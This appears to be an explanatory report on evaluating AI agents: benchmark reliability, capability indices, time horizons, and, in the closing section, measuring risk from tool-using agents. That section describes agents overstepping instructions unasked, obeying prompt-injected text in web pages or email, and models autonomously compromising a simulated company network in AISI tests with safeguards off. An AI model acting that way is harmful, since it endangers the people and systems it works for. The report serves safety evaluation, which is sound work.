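| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Fixed agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
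| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank fixed agents reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994. For ranking the underlying models, the values run from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks would raise them by at most about 0.10. USACO and Online-Mind2Web have the most tasks but are among the less reliable benchmarks for ranking models.

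These numbers are easier to interpret as the chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order. If abilities and errors follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.148 corresponds to a chance of about 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 0.841 corresponds to about 87%. For fixed agents, the chance is between 92% and 98%.

The low values for models are less certain than they appear in the table, because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. USACO has 13 models but 14 pairings of model and harness, so only one model ran in both harnesses. This provides almost no evidence about how much another harness would change the ranking, so the USACO estimate depends heavily on the researchers' starting assumptions. The researchers also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, this estimate is 0.151,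 with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

The choice of harnesses probably also makes model rankings look less stable than they would be in ordinary use. For most of the benchmarks, the leaderboard compares a general-purpose harness with one designed for that benchmark, and these two can differ much more than two mature harnesses usually do. A large gap between harnesses makes fixed agents easier to rank, but the underlying models are harder to rank when some of them suit one harness better than the other.

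Like the shares of variance, R depends on the choice of models. It falls when the models have similar abilities, because V_M is then smaller. The formula assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the future tasks the evaluator cares about, and that the harnesses are a fair sample of future harnesses. The first assumption is weaker when tasks are related, as in BOBA, whose 280 chains come from only 140 code repositories. Its researchers therefore widen their intervals to allow for similarities within each repository.

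A ranking can be reliable even when the scores behind it are not. A harder set of tasks or a weaker harness that lowers every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but it matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model passes 80% of tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability for scores was lower than for rankings on all nine benchmarks, and close to zero on several.

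### Dividing a fixed budget

The best way to spend a fixed number of trials depends on the claim they have to support.

| Claim | Where to spend the budget |
|---|---|
| This agent will pass a certain share of new tasks | Many tasks, one run each, with a second run on a random sample |
| This agent does a job correctly every time | At least k runs per task, on fewer tasks |
| This agent is better than that one | The same tasks for both, with repeated runs if the agents are similar |
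| This model is better than that one in most harnesses | More harnesses, with every model in each |
| This model is better across many kinds of work | More benchmarks, with fewer tasks from each |

For the success rate on new tasks, more runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + run-to-run variance/N) / M

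If an agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, 400 trials give a standard error of 6.8 percentage points when divided into 20 tasks with 20 runs each, 3.5 points with 100 tasks and four runs each, and 2.5 points with 400 tasks and one run each. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating all 400 trials as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

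Some repeats are still useful because a single run per task cannot show how much results vary between runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task would give the exact score, but the evaluator can only learn whether runs agree by repeating some tasks. The method therefore reserves part of the budget for repeats and chooses which tasks to repeat before seeing any results, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

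Repeated runs are more useful when comparing two similar agents. Pairing their results on the same tasks removes much of the effect of task difficulty, and Wang found that run-to-run variation is then usually the larger source of noise. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two checkpoints from a model's training, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from reruns.

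The number of tasks needed also depends on how close the agents' scores are. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) uses published results to test how small a share of a benchmark would lead to the same decisions as the whole. To decide which agent was better by any margin, 15% of the tasks was enough for AppWorld, a test set in simulated apps, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided. When only gaps above 10 points mattered, 35% was enough. Evaluators should therefore settle in advance how large a difference would change their decision.

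For a claim about models in most harnesses, R is highest when t/h = V_MT/V_MH, if every trial costs the same. In the illustrative example this ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the best use of 100 trials per model is about 14 tasks in seven harnesses, which gives R = 0.85. Four harnesses are more practical, though. R is still 0.83, there are fewer harnesses to connect, and the same number of trials can cover more tasks, which helps because 14 may be too few to represent the job.

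An evaluator making a claim about many kinds of work also has to allow for models that happen to suit one benchmark. In Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimates, the variance between models is about 0.61. Another 0.27 comes from how well models suit particular benchmarks, 0.30 from how well they suit particular combinations of benchmark and harness, and 0.13 from how well they suit particular harnesses regardless of benchmark. With one benchmark, one harness and unlimited tasks, R is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.13) = 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises R to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues project a rise from 0.44 to 0.75 with the same limited number of tasks in both cases.

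Running the leaderboard's nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that a balanced selection of tasks would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark from the existing results, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the top model in the full ranking also came first in 83% of the draws. Because these draws reuse the original trials, they show how closely a smaller test matches the full ranking, but not whether the full ranking is right.

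Results from outside the leaderboard are a better check. The researchers compared their adjusted ranking with four outside benchmarks, and it agreed with each one more closely than a plain average of scores did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its agreement averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the plain average. Each comparison used only 6 to 20 models, and chance could explain the advantage on any one of the four.

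Adding benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable only if they distinguish between models. CORE-Bench Hard contributed the most to the pooled ranking, and without it the nine-benchmark set no longer reached the researchers' target for reliability. Before paying for a new benchmark, an evaluator can run a few models of clearly different ability on a sample of its tasks, in two harnesses, and check that the models rank in the same order in both.

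## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

A plain average over several benchmarks is fair only if every model was tested on all of them, and most models haven't been. A model tested only on easy benchmarks can get a higher average than a better model tested only on hard ones. To compare the two, an evaluator has to express their results in a common unit, which can be an ability estimated from the results of many models or the time a skilled person needs for the same work.

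### A shared scale of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces a model's scores on many benchmarks to one number. The version that Epoch AI documents in 2026 uses 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is steep when the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then brings many of them within reach at once.

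Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, with difficulties of 1 and 2. Model X has an ability of 1.5, so it scores σ(1) = 73% on the easier benchmark and σ(−1) = 27% on the harder one. Model Y took only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability must be 2.5, since 2 × (2.5 − 2) = 1. Y's ability is therefore one unit higher than X's, even though X also scored 73% on the easier benchmark.

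This comparison works only because X has scores on both benchmarks. Without X's score on the harder one, an evaluator could raise both Y's ability and that benchmark's difficulty by any amount and still fit the data perfectly. A real fit also has to estimate the slopes, which requires the benchmarks to have more models in common. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

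The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

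### Where the index can mislead

Ho and colleagues use a model's average score on each benchmark because results for individual questions often aren't public, so the index depends on how designers group questions into benchmarks. If someone splits a coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, coding counts double. Suppose a model's coding results imply an ability of 2 and its image results an ability of 1. With one benchmark of each kind, the fit gives roughly 1.5. After the split, it gives roughly (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67. Overlapping benchmarks would have much the same effect, and coding has several. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a subset of SWE-bench.

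The scores also come from different setups. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself consistently, but took other scores from outside sources, which generally did not run every model in the same harness. If a model's harness suited it unusually well, its estimated ability includes part of that advantage.

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the curve is almost flat, and a wide range of difficulties would fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

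The most serious objection is that models of equal ability can have different strengths. The formula predicts the same score on a benchmark for any two models with the same C. Its predictions fit fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal test on which Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, that he called "Claudiness".

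Psychologists have a name for the property that fails here. A test has measurement invariance for a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the score, ξ is the ability that the test is meant to measure, and F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers of equal ability, in other words, belonging to the group makes no difference to the scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that comparisons between groups are valid only if this holds. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the ability is not the same thing in both groups. Their main concern is with human intelligence and personality tests given to language models, but they apply the same reasoning to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law almost six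 times the weight, and nobody has shown that law is the better sign of general ability.

The GeoBench result matters to agent evaluators because two models with the same index can differ a good deal on visual work, and adding more text benchmarks won't reveal the difference.

### Fitting individual tasks

Messier, the corpus that Krsteski and colleagues released in July 2026, avoids the problem of average scores because it stores results for individual tasks. It has 923,158 records from 745 agents on 11,891 tasks in 30 benchmarks. The researchers took the best harness for each model on each benchmark and fitted the Rasch model, an old formula from educational testing:

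P(model m completes task t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_t − θ_m))

Here θ_m is the model's ability and β_t is the task's difficulty. Splitting a benchmark does not change the estimates, because the tasks stay the same. But a benchmark's influence now depends on how many tasks and trials it has. Two function-calling tests supply 2,151 of the tasks in Messier, while RE-Bench, a set of long research-engineering problems, supplies five.

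For the 74 models in both sources, the Messier ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI. Separate rankings for programming and mathematics matched Epoch AI's own indices for those fields about as closely. If abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.84 means that the two rankings put a random pair of models in the same order about 82% of the time. This is good agreement for two quite different methods, but the sources are not independent because both include SWE-bench Verified. The correlation is also weak evidence that the rankings agree on models of similar ability, since a ranking that spans several generations of models contains many pairs that any method would order correctly.

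Krsteski and colleagues then examined how much a single ability score leaves out. They sorted the benchmarks into five groups (programming, research and reasoning, office work, graphical interfaces and function calling) and estimated each model's ability in each group. They then looked at the principal components, which are weighted combinations of these abilities chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained 54.8% of the variance, and the first three together explained 80%. One component would explain about 20% if the abilities were uncorrelated across groups, and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. A figure of 54.8% is what we would expect if the abilities in any two groups had a correlation of about 0.4.

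Across individual benchmarks, one component explained only 25% to 33.5% of the variance. Part of that drop is probably artificial. Most models lacked scores on many benchmarks, and the researchers filled each gap with the benchmark's average, which hides some of the correlation between benchmarks. They filled gaps in the five-group analysis the same way, so its 54.8% may also be too low.

### The effect of the scoring rule

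An evaluator has to decide what counts as success before putting a benchmark's scores on a shared scale. Three benchmarks in Messier record the result of every check within a task, so Krsteski and colleagues could score the same trials under different rules.

| Benchmark | Every check must pass | At least half must pass | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 30.3% | 29.3% |
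| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% |

HarveyAI-Lab has 23 to 194 checks per task, so missing a single point in a long legal document fails the trial. In an index, a score of 0.2% would make it look like one of the hardest benchmarks, while a score of 29% would put it within reach of models from 2025.

The agents ranked in nearly the same order under both rules, with a rank correlation of 0.975. With only five agents, a correlation of 0.975 results when two of them tie under one rule but not the other, and no pair changes places. A tie would be unsurprising under the all-or-nothing rule, because each agent tried each of the 1,000 tasks at most once, so a pass rate of 0.17% means fewer than ten passes among all five. Partial credit is therefore a much better basis for comparing these agents, though a law firm buying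 one would still need to know the all-or-nothing pass rate.

### Four abilities instead of one

A four-axis version of the index, from August 2026, addresses the objection that a single number hides particular weaknesses. It also puts people on the scale, which makes the problem clear because no single ordering of difficulty can fit both people and many models. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite.

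The extended formula gives each test-taker four abilities θ, and each benchmark four weights λ, a difficulty d and a guessing floor c:

expected score = c + (1 − c) σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

The floor is 0.25 for a test with four options, so a model that only guesses gets no credit. The axes take their names from the benchmarks that weigh most heavily on them. "Fluid intelligence" is based mostly on ARC-AGI and VPCT, a visual physics test, and "scientific knowledge and reasoning" on GPQA, FrontierMath and similar tests. "Agentic capabilities" is based mostly on long tasks such as SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, and "legacy QA" on older question sets. Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one did. The leading models score above every group of people on the science axis but below most groups on the fluid intelligence axis.

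The extra detail requires assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker. Without further constraints, repeated fits produced different axes. They agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as other people at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently. On the legacy axis, people lead the newest models mainly because nobody has run those models on the old tests.

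The four-axis version only partly addresses the worry about visual weaknesses, because none of its axes is vision. A model with poor vision and one that is bad at abstract puzzles could get the same low value for fluid intelligence. The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This is reasonable when an agent can extract the text of a drawing with code, but not when the task depends on a detail that only the image contains. A version that requires all of a benchmark's abilities at once would suit such tasks better, but the researchers could not get it to converge on a solution.

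### Measuring difficulty in human time

A manager can't tell from an ability score of 2.65 which jobs to hand over to an agent. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. It is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by how long human experts take.

To estimate the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

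P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time, h the horizon, and β how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. With β = 0.6, a typical value for METR's software tasks, an agent succeeds on 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon, 35% of those twice as long and 23% of those four times as long.

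The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who knows the code well would often be faster.

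The two scales agree closely for the models that have scores on both. Ho and colleagues found that ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They convert ability, C, to a horizon in minutes, h, with the formula h = e^(3.69C − 4.58). For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, close to METR's own measurement. But METR's tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the agreement doesn't show that either scale predicts how well a model will handle tasks that involve images or using a mouse.

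Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, to 31. Only five of those have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. In May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR applied the idea to other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* METR ran almost no new trials. It used nine existing benchmarks that had some information about how long the tasks take humans, along with published scores for many models. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed β = 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

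Scientific questions, contest mathematics and software all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for visual computer use were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter, lasting a few minutes at most. Poor vision can explain only part of this gap. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but the horizon was also about 50 times shorter on WebArena, where agents could read the page code as text. Epoch AI also found that agents can complete much of OSWorld with little or no use of the graphical interface.

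The method did not work for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, but this does not mean the model can do 17 hours of work. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose designers marked the parts of each video that matter for the question. Even the length of those parts had little or no effect on the model's success. A question about a longer video does not usually take more steps to answer, and a person with a video player can skip most of the video. Video length is therefore a poor proxy for the time a person would need, and measured human times might predict difficulty better.

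METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a β of 0.25, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. The rule is worth copying because the formula returns a horizon for any set of scores, even if task length is unrelated to difficulty.

### Computer-use horizons in 2026

Computer-use agents have improved a great deal since then. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In June 2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 44.33%, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

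A rough horizon follows from turning METR's formula around. If every task took the median time t, an agent with a success rate of p would have the horizon

h = t × 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

The table uses t = 96 minutes and β = 0.6. The last column repeats the calculation with partial credit, the average share of checkpoints passed.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Rough horizon | Partial credit | Result with partial credit |
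|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 20 minutes | 54.8% | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 1 hour 14 minutes | 77.7% | Nearly 7 hours |

The same calculation gives about five hours for the newer GPT-6 Astra, if the 72.6% OpenAI reported is the share of tasks completed in full.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which has much shorter tasks, gives a similar horizon of about 13 minutes, which is reassuring. But estimates far from the median task length depend heavily on the assumed slope. With β = 1.2, Opus 4.8's horizon would more than double, to 44 minutes, while Opus 5's would rise only to 84 minutes. The scoring rule matters even more, since counting partial credit multiplies both horizons by five or six. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts full completion, which is also closer to METR's definition.

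In mid-2026, horizons were still much longer for software than for computer use. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, puts the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. That is 15 times the rough computer-use horizon of the newer Opus 4.8. The gap for Opus 4.8 itself was probably larger, because its software horizon should be longer than that of Opus 4.5. The size of the gap is uncertain for the newest models, partly because METR's suite doesn't measure them well.

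The time a task takes people also predicts agents' success less well in computer use than in software. XLANG Lab found that 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take people less than half an hour. The second figure is thin evidence, because the percentages imply only nine such tasks, four of them hard. Still, it is plausible that some tasks are easy for people and hard for agents. One task has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. Length clearly matters too, since no model in XLANG Lab's analysis by task length completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

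### One number or a profile

A single index is most useful for comparing many models over many years. No benchmark stays informative from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026, so measuring a long trend requires linking old tests to new ones. Pooling scores from several benchmarks also makes a ranking more reliable. Separate scores are usually better for choosing an agent for a particular job.

Models with similar average scores can have different strengths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost identical partial-credit scores on OSWorld 2.0, at 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 led by 51.2% to 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision, and Opus led by 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks in which the agent should stop and ask the user. Users with different needs could therefore reasonably choose different models. The main weakness of profiles is that each score is based on fewer tasks. The visual comparison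 covers 45 tasks, but the one about asking the user covers only six, which is too few to base a choice on. Separate text and image scores also can't isolate the effect of modality unless the tests have matched content.

A high index score does not guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

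Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both by publishing the index together with the difference between each actual score and the score the formula predicts. If model X from the earlier example scored 15% on the harder benchmark, where the formula predicts 27%, the difference of −12 points would point to a specific weakness. A firm that needs an agent to read engineering drawings could use the index to rule out models that are clearly too weak, check the remaining models' differences on visual benchmarks, and spend its testing budget running two or three of them on its own drawings.

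## Measuring risk when an agent has tools

An agent that can run code, send email and change files can do harm with the same tools it uses for work. Evaluators may test what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, whether it refuses harmful requests, or whether it does harm during a harmless task. In the last case, the agent may overstep its instructions on its own, or it may obey hostile text that somebody has planted in a web page or email, an attack called prompt injection. Each question needs its own test, with rates calculated only over the cases in that test.

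| Question | Test | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent do the harm? | Dangerous tasks in a safe copy of the setting, with safeguards off and the best available set-up | All attempts at the dangerous tasks |
| Does it agree to do harm? | Harmful requests, with the safeguards that users would face | All harmful requests |
| Can hostile text mislead it? | Harmless tasks with planted text | Trials in which the agent meets the text |
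| Does it do harm unasked? | Ordinary tasks that leave room to overstep | All runs |

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A model may be able to break into a network but refuse to do it for a user, or it may refuse openly harmful requests but obey a hostile note in a calendar entry. The damage also depends on the agent's permissions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake that would only produce bad text in a chat can delete a file or leak a secret in live software. An evaluator should therefore report what the agent's account allowed it to do.

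### Looking for the most a model can do

A low score makes a model look safer than it is if the evaluator used a weaker harness or a smaller budget than someone misusing the model would. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with better prompts, a better harness, better tools and a larger budget.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites an early measurement of this gap by Pimpale and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Starace's own experiment from June 2026 shows that the gap can still be large in newer models. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. One harness was a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and the other two made the model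 plan first. On the second level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points lower in the plain loop, its worst harness, than in its best. GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses differed by only 6 points.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. But on the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained more from planning than the other Claude models did, so evaluators can't assume that elicitation will matter less as models improve.

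The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that hit a software fault in the connection to the model. If those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The plain loop also had a web browser where the other harnesses had a search tool, so the tools may explain part of the difference. These caveats matter much more to someone studying harnesses than to a safety evaluator, who would have underestimated Opus in either case. Even the best scores were probably too low, because Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

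Small token budgets can also hide ability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. The leading models' time horizon on such tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. These horizons are for an 80% chance of success, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%.

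Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks. AISI estimates that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time a person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Tokens are not the only limit, however. If they were, a budget 20 times larger should have made the horizon at least 20 times longer, but the horizon grew only sevenfold.

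METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 hardly improved with four times the budget is compatible with this, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Small token budgets also make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, the trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 100 million tokens on the longest task, had the model summarise old steps when the history grew long, and let agents submit answers repeatedly. In the cyber tests, the harness reported whether the agent had succeeded. Such feedback is realistic for a break-in but much less so for a chemical procedure, where checking an answer may require a laboratory. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so they regard the results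 as lower bounds. They also warn that a time or turn limit may stop a score from rising, which would look the same as the model reaching the limit of its ability.

Refusals also distort measurements of ability, because a model that declines a dangerous task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. When AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, the quality problems it highlighted included refusals and faults in tool use. Evaluators who want to measure ability should switch off the safeguards if the developer allows it, and count any remaining refusals separately from failures.

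### The UK AI Security Institute's hardest network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported the strongest result so far from this kind of test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise it in any run, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, without human help, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished.

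Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of five hours and $50 come from the fastest run.

Thesis9's news article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions, which affect the result in different directions.

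| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | The result shows ability, not what a member of the public could get from the model |
| Automated defences but no security team watching | Easier than a network with active defenders |
| A set-up error gave extra access to internal systems, though no login details | Easier, and a poor test of breaking in from outside |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
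| A fairly small network without cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |

Because of the set-up error, the models in effect started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version. Until then, the result is good evidence that the models can take over such a network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get one.

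Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 74% at the 95% confidence level, but only on this network. More runs wouldn't support a claim about company networks in general, because they would still sample only one task. The test also has no human baseline. The five months that some coverage compared with the five-hour run is how long AISI took to build the network, not to attack it.

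The result is still a large change from April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is, so the two results don't give a rate of progress.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second condition. The lack of defenders and the extra access leave some room to dispute how hardened the target was. But AISI also regards the result as a lower bound on the models' ability, since passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do.

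GPT-5.6 Sol's zero is easier to misread. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on complete attack scenarios of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. On challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, the results were as follows:

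| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol clearly had some of the relevant skills, but its score on Zero Energy didn't reflect them. A test series therefore needs tasks well below the danger threshold, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it. The labels "easy" and "hard" also need checking. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so either the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models or there are too few challenges to tell.

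### Dangerous abilities with and without tools

The paired tool test also works for dangerous tasks, but a safety evaluator uses the two scores differently. The score with tools is the better estimate of the danger. The gain over the score without tools helps the evaluator decide which tools to restrict.

In biology, developers can limit access to specialised AI tools, such as protein models, but an agent with a code interpreter may be able to build a substitute. AISI tested this in October 2026 by asking coding agents to re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that agents succeed, withholding the original tool offers less protection, and a baseline run without it no longer measures what the agent can do without the tool's function.

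A test in biology or chemistry should have at least three conditions: no tools, general tools such as web search and a code interpreter, and general tools plus a specialised tool. Suppose an agent scores 20%, 45% and 50% under these conditions (invented figures). The general tools, which everyone has, add 25 points and the specialised tool adds 5, so restricting the specialised tool would lower the score by only that much. Without the second condition, evaluators would see only the 30-point total and could wrongly attribute much of it to the specialised tool.

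### When weakness looks like safety

AgentHarm and OS-Harm are among the tests that measure harmful actions by agents. AgentHarm concentrates on openly malicious requests. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* that both tests define success over several steps. When an agent starts a harmful task but doesn't finish it, the evaluator may not know whether it refused partway through or lacked the ability to finish.

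The harm rate mixes willingness with competence:

harmful tasks completed = share attempted × share of attempts completed

The following agents are invented.

| Agent | Harmful tasks attempted | Attempts completed | Harmful tasks completed | Matched harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90% |

Both agents complete 18% of the harmful tasks, but agent B refuses most of them, while agent A tries nearly all of them and fails. If a better harness made agent A as competent as agent B, agent A would complete 81% of the tasks, even with the same refusal rate. A developer who relied on the 18% could badly underestimate the risk from the next version of the model.

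Evaluators can correct for this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that uses the same tools and takes about the same number of steps. For example, sending a fraudulent invoice could be paired with sending a genuine one. Evaluators then report the harm rate alongside the success rate on harmless tasks. Dividing agent A's harm rate of 18% by its harmless success rate of 20% gives 90%, which recovers its willingness. This calculation is unreliable when the harmless success rate is very low or the paired tasks are not equally hard, so evaluators should also count refusals directly. The harmless tasks also reveal when an agent looks safe because it refuses everything.

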